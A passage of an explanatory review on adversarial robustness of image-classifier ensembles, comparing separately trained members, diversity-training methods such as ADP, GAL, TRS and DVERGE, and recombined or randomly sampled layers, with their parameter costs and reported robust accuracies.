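# Sampled Sub-Models, Adversarial Robustness and Parameter Cost

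## Background: robust accuracy and the different ways to count sub-models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image recognition, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a small network classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% after a one-step attack shifted each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

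One defence is to combine the answers of several classifiers in an ensemble, where each complete classifier is called a sub-model. Defenders hope that a change to the input that misleads one sub-model will not mislead the others. They can train and store every sub-model separately or generate many sub-models from a few trained weights, and researchers speak of "the number of models" in both cases. Whether robustness rises with that number, and how many more parameters (trained weights that the defender has to store) each gain requires, depends a good deal on what one counts.

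### Perturbation limits and robust accuracy

Any image can become any other image if the changes are large enough, so a claim of robustness needs a perturbation limit, written ε. Most work on ensembles uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. The size of the change that ε allows depends on the pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues set ε = 8 for colour photographs with values from 0 to 255, or 8/255 (about 0.031) on a scale from 0 to 1. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) scales pixels from −1 to 1, so its ε = 0.01 is 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly a sixth of the limit Mądry and colleagues use.

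Within the limit, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most harm. For a network with weights θ, an image x with true label y, and a loss J that grows as the answer gets worse, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a solution. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, whose sign at each pixel shows whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss. The attacker then moves each pixel one small step in that direction, pulls any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. With these settings, a pixel that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive would reach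 108 in four steps and stay there.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that gradient-based attackers will not do much better. But they tested single networks with fixed weights, so the result may not hold for a set of sub-models that changes from one prediction to the next.

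Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training procedure. At each step the trainer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) defines adversarial risk as the expected error when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every input. True robust accuracy is one minus that risk. A real attack may miss the worst perturbation, so measured robust accuracy can be too high, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry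 and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one.

Robust accuracy also depends on how the results of several attacks are combined. Suppose that two attacks each fool a model on 30% of the images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% against each attack, but 40% if an image counts only when the model classifies it correctly under both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend the stricter count in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2021) applies it to its ensembles, which must correctly classify all five white-box versions of an image or, in the transfer tests, all thirty transferred versions.

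### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's weights and can compute gradients on it directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and applies it to the target. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on unchanged images. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% as a white-box attack, to 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they were computed on a copy that had not undergone adversarial training. A defence may therefore look strong against transferred perturbations only because they were computed on a poorly chosen model.

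An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after the defender has fixed every detail of it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places adaptive attacks within the white-box category, because full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its defences. In practice, a white-box attack is not always adaptive, because an attacker can know every weight and still run a procedure that does not suit the target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already evaluated with adaptive attacks.

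Random defences require one such adjustment. If the classifier changes with every query, the gradient from one query may be useless for the next. The standard remedy, which Tramèr and colleagues describe, is to average the gradient over many random draws and follow that average. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this can still fail against a small set of distinct sub-models, because the averaged direction may not make any of them misclassify the input.

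### Stored, sampled and possible sub-models

Take a network with three layers and keep two differently trained copies, a and b, of each layer. To build a classifier, pick one copy for layer one, one for layer two and one for layer three. There are eight ways to do it:

aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba, bbb.

If each layer holds 1,000 weights, a single network needs 3,000 and this construction needs 6,000. Eight separately trained networks would need 24,000. In general, M copies of each of L layers give M^L combinations with M times the weights of a single network. A third copy of every layer would give the toy network 27 combinations and 9,000 weights.

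The eight sub-models share many of their layers, however. The combination aaa has at least one layer in common with every other combination except bbb. A set of sub-models that share no layers can have at most two members, the same as the number of stored networks. Lee and colleagues, who use random layer sampling, point out that any particular combination has only a 1 in M^L chance of being drawn. In the toy network that chance is one in eight, but a new draw still repeats, on average, half the layers of any given sub-model.

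No one trains or runs all the combinations. Lee and colleagues store two networks (M = 2), draw three sub-models in each training step (K = 3), and classify an image by averaging the outputs of ten newly drawn sub-models (N = 10). Cai and colleagues keep two copies of each of the 21 convolutional layers in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which gives about 2.1 million possible paths. They train three paths per step. In their main use of the method, they then extract one path and discard the rest.

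| Quantity | Symbol | Lee and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored networks, or copies of each layer | M | 2 | 2 during training |
| Training samples per step | K | 3 | 3 |
| Sampled sub-models per prediction | N | 10 | 1 |
| Possible combinations | M^L | 2^L | 2^21, about 2.1 million |
| Sub-models behind a white-box attack | none | 1; also 5, 10 and 15 | 1, the extracted path |

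"Sub-model" has different meanings in these papers. Lee and colleagues use it for one of the two stored networks, while Cai and colleagues use it for any path through their network. From here on, a sub-model is one complete classifier, whether the defender stores it separately or assembles it from shared weights.

The table's last row counts the attacker's sub-models, which are easy to overlook. In the main test by Lee and colleagues, the attacker draws one sub-model and computes the perturbation on it with full knowledge of its weights. The defender then draws ten new sub-models to produce the answer. Lee and colleagues call this a white-box attack, but for those ten sub-models it is closer to a transfer attack between partly overlapping networks. In a second test, the attacker can use up to fifteen sub-models. A robust accuracy for N sub-models is hard to interpret without also knowing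 how many the attacker used.

### Averaged and randomized ensembles

An averaged ensemble runs all its members and averages their outputs. In *Learning from Peers* (2025), these outputs are each member's class probabilities, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest mean probability. A randomized ensemble draws one member for each input according to fixed probabilities and returns that member's answer.

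The attacker has a different task in each case. Against an averaged ensemble, one perturbation has to raise the mean probability of some wrong class above that of the right one. Misleading most members is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose there are two classes and three members. If the members under attack give the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the mean is 0.43 and the ensemble errs, although two members are right. If they give 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6 and the ensemble answers correctly, although two members are wrong. Only a majority vote, which ignores the members' confidence, forces the attacker to mislead more than half of them.

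Confidence plays no part in a randomized ensemble. The attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the draw, so the aim is to maximize the total probability of the members that it fools:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) \ne y\},$$

where p_i is the chance of drawing member f_i and the indicator equals 1 when that member errs. In the first example above, a randomized ensemble with equal probabilities would answer correctly two times in three, and in the second only one time in three. If two members have no adversarial perturbation in common, the attacker can fool either of them but succeeds only half the time. If a single perturbation fools both, the draw protects nobody. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in their 2023 paper that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its weakest member, a guarantee that averaging does not offer.

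The scheme of Lee and colleagues combines the two designs by drawing N sub-models at random and averaging them. At N = 1 it is a plain randomized ensemble. As N grows, the average approaches the mean over all M^L combinations and varies less from query to query, so the attacker faces something closer to one fixed averaged ensemble.

### Parameters, training and prediction

Parameter cost is the number of trained weights that the defender stores. It is a poor guide to the computation needed for training or for answering a query, and a method can be low on one of these measures and high on another.

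For example, the two-network scheme of Lee and colleagues stores twice the weights of a single network, but with N = 10 each prediction takes ten passes through a full-size network. An averaged ensemble of ten separately trained networks would need the same ten passes and ten times the weights of a single network, so layer sampling saves storage here but not computation. Randomized ensembles save computation instead, because they store every member but run only one per prediction. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 experiments, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks took 1.1 billion arithmetic operations per image when randomized and 4.4 billion when averaged.

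Making a prediction takes memory for the weights and for the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. Cai and colleagues activate one path at a time, so the intermediate results take about as much memory as in a single network, but the stored weights double. Extracting one path for use also removes the doubling. However, their procedure trains each extracted path further. If a defender extracts three paths and trains them separately, the paths no longer share weights and count as three stored networks.

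Training compute does not necessarily track parameter count. When every sub-model in a training step learns from the weaknesses of every other, as in the method of Cai and colleagues, compute grows with the square of K, the number of sub-models. Three sub-models make six ordered pairs, and six make thirty. Adversarial training adds no weights to a network, but a seven-step attack raises the number of gradient computations per update from one to about eight.

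### Three views on where the weights should go

One view is that the defender should add separately trained networks, because an attack would then have to mislead most of them. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), the failure probability of a majority vote also falls exponentially with the number of members if they fail independently. Lee and colleagues argue that a few stored networks are enough, because recombining their layers supplies a large and varied set of sub-models without extra weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper, which compares ensembles with larger single networks, raises a third view, that the parameters should go into one adversarially trained network.

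## The view that more separately trained networks give more robustness

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *DVERGE* that a perturbation usually has to push several members of an averaged ensemble towards the same wrong answer to fool it. For example, suppose three members sort a photograph of a dog into one of ten classes, and an attack misleads all three. Each gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, but the first gives 0.6 to "cat", the second 0.6 to "horse" and the third 0.6 to "deer", with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other classes. The average for "dog" is 0.3 and no wrong class averages more than about 0.21, so the ensemble answers correctly although every member is wrong. Each additional member with different weaknesses makes a successful attack harder to find.

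The members also do not need to be robust individually. Yang and colleagues start from the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can alter. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on these features, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Yang and colleagues, adversarially trained ensembles classified 77% to 79% of unchanged images correctly, compared with about 94% for conventionally trained ones. If each member could keep its non-robust features, and the members relied on different ones, the ensemble might gain robustness and lose little accuracy.

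### Why retraining from new random weights gives little

The simplest way to get several networks is to train one design several times from different random initial weights. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain why this approach is weak in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. Each network minimizes its own loss on the same data, and nothing in that loss discourages it from resembling the others. Training the networks together on the sum of their losses makes no difference, because they share no weights and each receives the same gradient as it would alone. The networks tend to end up with similar predictions and internal representations, so a perturbation that fools one often fools the rest.

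To measure how much robustness is gained by combining separately trained networks, Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each whole ensemble with 50-step PGD from five random starting points. With ε = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, about a third of the usual 8/255, robust accuracy was 1.1% with three members, 1.8% with five and 2.8% with eight. Cai and colleagues ran the same attack on one member taken from a published ensemble of each size and found a robust accuracy of 0.1% each time. Combining eight networks therefore raised robust accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. At ε = 0.02, all of these ensembles scored zero.

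Extra members did not help against transfer attacks either. When Yang and colleagues computed the perturbations on other conventionally trained ensembles, accuracy at ε = 0.01 was 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.7% for the three sizes. Researchers who favour larger ensembles have therefore looked for training methods that force the members to differ from one another.

### Different wrong answers: ADP

Pang and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which leaves the members free to agree on the right class and pushes them to disagree about the wrong ones. The trainer takes the probabilities that a member assigns to the wrong classes and rescales them into an arrow of length 1. With one arrow per member as the columns of a matrix V, the regularizer for an image x with label y is

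$$\mathrm{ADP}_{\alpha,\beta}(x,y) = \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\bar f(x)) + \beta \log \det(V^\top V).$$

The trainer subtracts this quantity from the members' summed classification losses, so training increases it. The determinant is the squared volume that the arrows span. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For a picture of a dog, if both members put all their leftover probability on "cat", c is 1 and the volume is 0. If one puts it all on "cat" and the other on "horse", c is 0 and the volume is 1, its maximum.

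The first term, weighted by α, is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. Pang and colleagues prove that the method needs this term. The volume depends only on the directions of the arrows, so without the entropy term the best solution gives the true class a probability of 1 and leaves the members no probability to distribute differently among the other classes.

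The formula also limits how many members can differ fully. Probabilities are never negative, so two arrows are at right angles only if the members put their leftover probability on separate classes. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image. Eight members would have to divide these nine among themselves, and with ten members the volume would always be zero. A dataset with more classes eases this limit, but *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) reports that ADP's benefit shrinks quickly as the number of classes grows, so a shortage of wrong classes is probably not ADP's main problem.

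A more likely explanation is that ADP shapes the predictions on ordinary training images, while the attacker exploits how predictions change when an image is slightly perturbed. In a three-member ADP ensemble, Yang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of attacks transferred from one member to another. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose only from 9.3% with three members to 12.7% with eight, and part of that gain may not be real. At ε = 0.02, the eight-member ensemble scored 4.9% under white-box attack but 0.4% under transfer attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the ensemble's gradients misdirected the white-box attack.

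### Different gradients: GAL and TRS

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) tried to separate the gradients that the attacker follows. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalizes members whose loss gradients with respect to the image point in similar directions. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the goal as gradients that are diametrically opposed, so that a step that harms one member helps another. Huang and colleagues use a closely related penalty, the sum of the cosines between all pairs of gradients:

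$$L_g = \sum_{1 \le i < j \le M} \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|},$$

where g_i is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the image.

As an ensemble grows, its members' gradients can oppose one another less. Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but three cannot all oppose one another exactly. The average cosine between pairs of M gradients cannot fall below −1/(M − 1), because the squared length of a sum of unit-length gradients is never negative. The lowest possible average is −0.5 for three members, −0.25 for five and about −0.14 for eight, so gradients in a large ensemble can on average be only slightly more opposed than gradients at right angles.

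Gradients at right angles still offer some protection when the attacker's limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm). If the losses are roughly linear, an attacker who splits the effort equally among M members with gradients of equal length can raise each loss by only 1/√M as much as in an attack on that member alone, or 58% for three members and 35% for eight. Under the ℓ∞ limit used in most image tests, this protection may vanish. For example, if each member responds to a different group of pixels, the gradients are at right angles, but the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε and harm all the members at once.

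The measured results for GAL are mixed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose from 9.3% with three members to 32.2% with five and 38.8% with eight, but accuracy under transfer attacks at ε = 0.03 fell from 39.8% to 33.3% and then 21.7%. Within the three-member ensemble, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the members. Huang and colleagues, who combine their gradient penalty with a special form of dropout, found that disagreement among members grows slowly with ensemble size. Their disagreement score runs from 0, when the members are always all right or all wrong together, to 1, when they split as evenly as possible on every image. On CIFAR-100, moving from three members to five raised the score from 0.228 to 0.246, while the score for conventionally trained ensembles fell slightly, from 0.191 to 0.187.

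*TRS* (2021), which introduces transferability-reduced smooth ensembles, offers an explanation for such weak results. A network is smooth if its loss gradient changes little when the image changes a little. Without smoothness, two networks can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still draw nearly the same boundary between classes. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class fools two networks F and G together:

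$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The numerator contains the two networks' average losses on unchanged images. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network has for the chosen wrong class, B is the maximum length of their gradients, S̄ is the largest cosine between those gradients, and β is larger for less smooth networks. The result holds for an ℓ2 limit small enough to keep the denominator positive. If the gradients change from identical to perpendicular, S̄ falls from 1 to 0, but the expression in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71. Halving B halves the whole middle term, so shortening the gradients can affect this bound more than making them point in different directions.

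The TRS loss for a pair of members therefore penalizes both similarity and gradient length:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRS}} = \lambda_a\,|\cos(g_F, g_G)| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta}\big(\|g_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|g_G(\hat x)\|_2\big).$$

The absolute value makes right angles between gradients the optimum, because networks with opposed gradients would contradict each other. For the second term, the trainer searches near each image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. The weights λ_a and λ_b set the balance between the terms.

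Experiments that remove parts of the loss support this account. Against three 50-step attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, ensembles trained with the similarity term alone had 0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the training images themselves raised accuracy to 16–18%, and the full method reached about 51%. At ε = 0.02, the full method fell to 15–17%. A penalty on gradient length can also make a single network more robust, so much of the gain may come from stronger members rather than from their variety. This counts against the view that more networks give more robustness.

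### Different learned weaknesses: DVERGE

In DVERGE, Yang and colleagues try to find what each ensemble member has wrongly learned and train the other members to avoid it.

1. Train every member on unchanged images in the usual way.
2. At the start of each pass through the training data, choose one layer l at random.
3. Draw pairs of unrelated images, for example a ship x and a dog x_s.
4. For each member j, alter the dog within a limit ε until layer l of that member responds almost as it does to the ship. Yang and colleagues use ten PGD steps for this.
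5. Update each member once on the altered images from all the other members, with "dog" as the correct label.

Step 4 is called feature distillation, and its result solves

$$x'_{j} = \arg\min_{z:\ \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where f_j^l is the output of layer l in member j. A person still sees a dog, but member j tends to see a ship, so the altered image exposes one of its weaknesses. Step 5 then trains each member i to minimize

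$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathcal{L}_{i}(x'_{j},\, y_s),$$

where y_s is the label "dog" and the average runs over images and layers.

Yang and colleagues first considered maximizing each member's loss when the altered dog is labeled "ship". That loss has no upper limit, so training could become unstable. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), which introduced the ensemble method iGAT, describes a second version that kept a separate classification loss for unchanged images. Yang and colleagues dropped this loss too, because the altered dog is so close to the original that a member that learns to classify one largely learns to classify the other.

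In adversarial training, a network learns from attacks on itself, whereas each member of a DVERGE ensemble learns only from the weaknesses of the other members. A member may keep its own weaknesses as long as the others do not share them. This keeps weaknesses separate well in a small ensemble. With three members and ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another.

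The table gives white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 under 50-step PGD with five random starts. Yang and colleagues tested the whole ensembles and averaged three training runs. Cai and colleagues tested the individual members on a different random sample of images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Training | Whole ensemble of 3 | Whole ensemble of 5 | Whole ensemble of 8 | One member from 3 | One member from 5 | One member from 8 |
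|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ADP | 9.3% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| GAL | 9.3% | 32.2% | 38.8% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| DVERGE | 37.4% | 47.7% | 56.5% | 13.8% | 20.7% | 27.8% |

DVERGE gives the clearest support for larger ensembles. Robust accuracy rises by 19 points as the ensemble grows from three members to eight, while accuracy on unchanged images stays between 91% and 92%. Running the attack for 500 or 1,000 steps lowered the white-box results by at most 1.2 points, so the attack had not stopped too early, though a different attack could still lower them further.

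Part of the gain comes from training with more partners rather than from combining more answers. A single member's robust accuracy doubles, from 13.8% to 27.8%, when it trains with seven partners instead of two. Under transfer attacks at ε = 0.03, one member does nearly as well as its whole ensemble, scoring 49.6% against 51.0% for the ensemble of three and 57.4% against 65.0% for the ensemble of eight. A defender who trained eight networks and kept one would retain most of the protection against such attacks. Training with more partners slightly lowers a member's accuracy on unchanged images, from 90% in the set of three to about 88% in the set of eight.

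Larger perturbations remove most of the white-box gain. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the whole ensembles reach only 2.2%, 5.2% and 10.7% accuracy. Transfer attacks also become stronger when the attacker knows the defence and trains DVERGE ensembles to generate the perturbations. Accuracy at ε = 0.03 then drops from 51.0% to 23.8% for three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight. In both tests, accuracy still rises with more members, but it starts low.

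These comparisons change both the number of members and the distillation limit, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five and eight. A separate experiment in the same paper varies the two independently. Each cell below gives white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01, then transfer accuracy at ε = 0.03.

| Distillation limit | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
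| 0.03 | 22.7% / 4.2% | 43.1% / 30.5% | 51.9% / 42.8% |
| 0.05 | 32.3% / 26.6% | 48.9% / 57.2% | 57.9% / 63.6% |
| 0.07 | 40.0% / 53.2% | 42.3% / 66.5% | 52.4% / 71.3% |

Returns mostly diminish after five members. With the limit at 0.05, the fourth and fifth members add an average of 8.3 points each to white-box accuracy, and the sixth to eighth add 3.0 each. For transfer attacks, the averages are 15.3 and 2.1 points. The exception is white-box accuracy with a limit of 0.07, which hardly changes between three and five members. In that five-member ensemble, 79% of the perturbations computed on the second member also fooled the fourth, and 48% of those computed on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues do not settle the cause. Two members that share a weakness add less than two with different weaknesses would, and a larger ensemble has more pairs that could share one.

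DVERGE is not the strongest of these methods on every test. *TRS* reports between 37% and 41% for DVERGE against the three attacks at ε = 0.01 on which the TRS method scored about 51%. Both methods are far less robust than adversarial training at larger values of ε.

### Ensembles of adversarially trained members

A defender can also combine networks that are already robust. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five and eight networks on adversarial examples computed against the whole ensemble, with ten PGD steps and ε = 8/255. White-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 was 48.2%, 48.5% and 48.9%. Going from three networks to eight raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 points and accuracy on unchanged images from 77.2% to 79.4%. Under this attack, the ensemble of three adversarially trained networks was more than four times as accurate as an ensemble of eight DVERGE networks.

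Adding DVERGE's loss to adversarial training reversed the trend. White-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 44.1% with three members to 42.2% with five and 40.8% with eight, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 81.4% to 85.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each member's DVERGE term, which is a sum over the other members and so grows with the ensemble and outweighs the adversarial training term. When they halved its weight for eight members, robustness at large ε improved and accuracy on unchanged images fell. Tuning therefore explains part of the decline, but the members also have limited capacity, and capacity used for varied non-robust features is not available for robust ones.

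*Learning from Peers* proposes collaborative ensemble adversarial training, in which each member concentrates on the images that divide the others. The paper objects that most earlier methods train the members independently, and cites iGAT and the synergy-of-experts method of Cui and colleagues (2022) in this connection. With three members a, b and c, an attacked image matters most to a when b and c disagree about it, because a's answer may then decide the result. The trainer adds this term to member a's classification loss, multiplied by a further weight:

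$$L^{D}_{\mathrm{adv}} = e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)|}\;|f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)|^2.$$

Here x̃ is the attacked version of x, h is the probability a member gives the true class, and f_a is the output of member a. The squared difference penalizes a when the attack changes its output. With μ = 5, an image on which b and c give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 receives a factor of e^3.5, or about 33. If both give 0.9, the factor is 1. A similar term for unchanged images preserves accuracy on them.

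With three ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, the method scored 59.3% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 and 51.8% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Six rival ensemble methods in the same comparison, including ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE, scored between 42.6% and 51.4% under PGD. The two collaborative terms account for about three points, less than half of this lead, since the ensemble still scored 56.4% without them. In that basic version, the adversarial examples target the whole ensemble and each member has its own optimizer, whereas the rival methods lack one or the other.

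A fourth member raised accuracy under AutoAttack by no more than 1.4 points, to at most 53.2%, and did not raise accuracy under PGD. In the same comparison, DVERGE gained more from a fourth member, between 3.0 and 3.5 points under AutoAttack, but remained below 48%. *Learning from Peers* notes that training time increases markedly with each network and that three members have become a common choice.

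More recent work has tried giving each ensemble member different information. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) trains ten classifiers on different selections of the input features, adds random noise to the training data, and draws about a third of the classifiers at random for each prediction. The paper tests this scheme on 600 artificial examples with ten features each, against an attacker who sees only the predicted labels. The attack succeeded every time against a single conventional classifier and 32.5% of the time against the ensemble. Removing the feature selection raised the success rate to 51.5%, while removing the random draw raised it to 35.6%, so feature selection contributed far more than the draw. The paper does not vary the number of classifiers, and results on a synthetic problem of this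 size offer little guidance on how many image networks a defender should train.

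## The view that recombined layers can replace extra networks

Each new member of the ensembles described so far adds a full set of weights. Recombining layers should require fewer weights per sub-model, because M copies of each of L layers give M^L sub-models with only M times the weights. ResNet-20, for example, has about 270,000 weights. Adding a second copy of its 19 main convolutional layers brings the total to about 540,000 and creates 2^19, or 524,288, sub-models. The same number of separately trained networks would have about 140 billion weights.

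These combinations help the defender only if they classify images well, even though most of them occur rarely or never in training. They must also have different weaknesses, even though they share many layers. There is good evidence that recombined layers classify well, but much weaker evidence that they add robustness.

### Recombination and ordinary accuracy

*Virtual neural networks* (Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of the idea. The researchers split ResNet-20 into 11 blocks, store two copies of each block, and pick 20 of the 2,048 possible combinations at random before training. They then train all 20 together, using the loss of their averaged prediction plus 0.15 times the sum of their individual losses. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble classified 93.40% of unchanged images correctly. Two separately trained networks, which have the same number of weights as the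 ensemble, reached 92.76%, and four reached 93.42%. Each figure is the best of ten runs.

Two stored networks therefore performed as well as four, although the 20 combinations took 53 milliseconds to classify a batch of 50 images and the four networks took 15. Recombination replaced fewer networks with EfficientNet-B0, a larger classifier. Ten combinations of two stored networks scored 95.72% on CIFAR-10, between two separate networks (95.54%) and three (95.88%). Most of the benefit also came from the early combinations. Hurtik and colleagues found that the number of ResNet-20 combinations had a 0.95 correlation with accuracy over the range from 2 to 10, but only 0.62 over the range from 2 to 30.

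Hurtik and colleagues also expect the scheme to help against adversarial perturbations. A shared block receives differently processed versions of the same image from the blocks before it, and training should make it less sensitive to such differences. They ran no attacks, so this is a conjecture. One failed experiment also complicates the idea that the benefit comes from variety among the combinations. When they spread the chosen combinations evenly over the full set instead of drawing them at random, accuracy fell below that of a baseline, and they found no explanation.

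### Switching a few large blocks

Two defences from 2019 recombine large blocks of layers and draw one sub-model at random for each input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Block Switching*, use several versions of a single block. They train several networks separately, keep the lower part of each as a "channel", and replace the upper parts with a single new one trained to work with any of the channels. One switched block with M channels gives only M sub-models, and the channels contain nearly all the layers, so the number of weights grows almost as fast as in an ordinary ensemble.

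The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time against an ordinary network, 22.2% of the time against the defence with five channels and 12.1% with nine. These rates are close to one in five and one in nine, as expected if each perturbation fooled exactly one channel and succeeded only when the defence happened to draw that channel. If that is the explanation, an attacker who targeted several channels together could undo much of the gain.

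Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, place several switching blocks in a row, so that the number of combinations multiplies with each block. They train the blocks from the bottom up. First they train M complete networks from different random weights, freeze the first block of each, and discard the rest. They then train M versions of the second block while the first block keeps switching, so that every second block learns to work with every first block. Training time grows with the number of versions, not the number of combinations.

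With two switching blocks on CIFAR-10, more copies meant more resistance to PGD:

| Copies of each block | Possible sub-models | Attacks resisted | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29.2% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 61.0% | 78.9% |
| 20 | 400 | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| 30 | 900 | 69.7% | 78.7% |

The third column averages over several perturbation limits and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. An image given a different wrong label counts as resisted, so these percentages are higher than robust accuracy would be. The two blocks together make up the whole network, so thirty copies take about thirty times the weights of one. The first nine extra copies added 3.5 points each, the next ten about 0.6 each, and the last ten 0.3 each. The comparison does not include thirty complete networks drawn at random, which would need about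 the same number of weights and show whether recombining their blocks adds anything.

A smaller experiment in the same paper addresses that question more directly. Wang and colleagues split the network into one, two or three switching blocks and kept five copies of each block, which gives 5, 25 or 125 sub-models from what they describe as the same number of weights. They used PGD with the C&W loss function. At ε = 8/255, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with one block, 81.2% with two and 65.9% with three. At ε = 2/255, the rates were 16.4%, 10.0% and 13.1%.

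This is the most direct support for the view, because the number of sub-models rises while the weights stay fixed. The gain is modest, however. Multiplying the number of sub-models by 25 reduced the attack's success at the usual limit by about 20 points, and the third block also lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 78.7% to 74.9%.

### Random layer sampling

Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to individual layers. For each layer l, their method draws a vector r_l with one entry for each stored copy. One entry is 1 and the rest are 0, and the copy marked with 1 supplies the weights for that layer:

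$$r_l \sim \mathrm{Categorical}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_l(m) = 1, \qquad w_l = \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_l(m)\,W_l^{(m)}.$$

Here W_l^(m) is the m-th copy of layer l and μ_m is the probability of choosing it. With M = 2 and equal probabilities, each layer is drawn separately, and either copy has probability 1/2. The resulting sub-model has the same structure as each stored network.

In each training step the trainer draws K = 3 sub-models, averages their outputs into F(x), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the average. Lee and colleagues call this group optimization. They justify it with an identity for the squared error, where y is the correct output and f_k is the output of the k-th sub-model:

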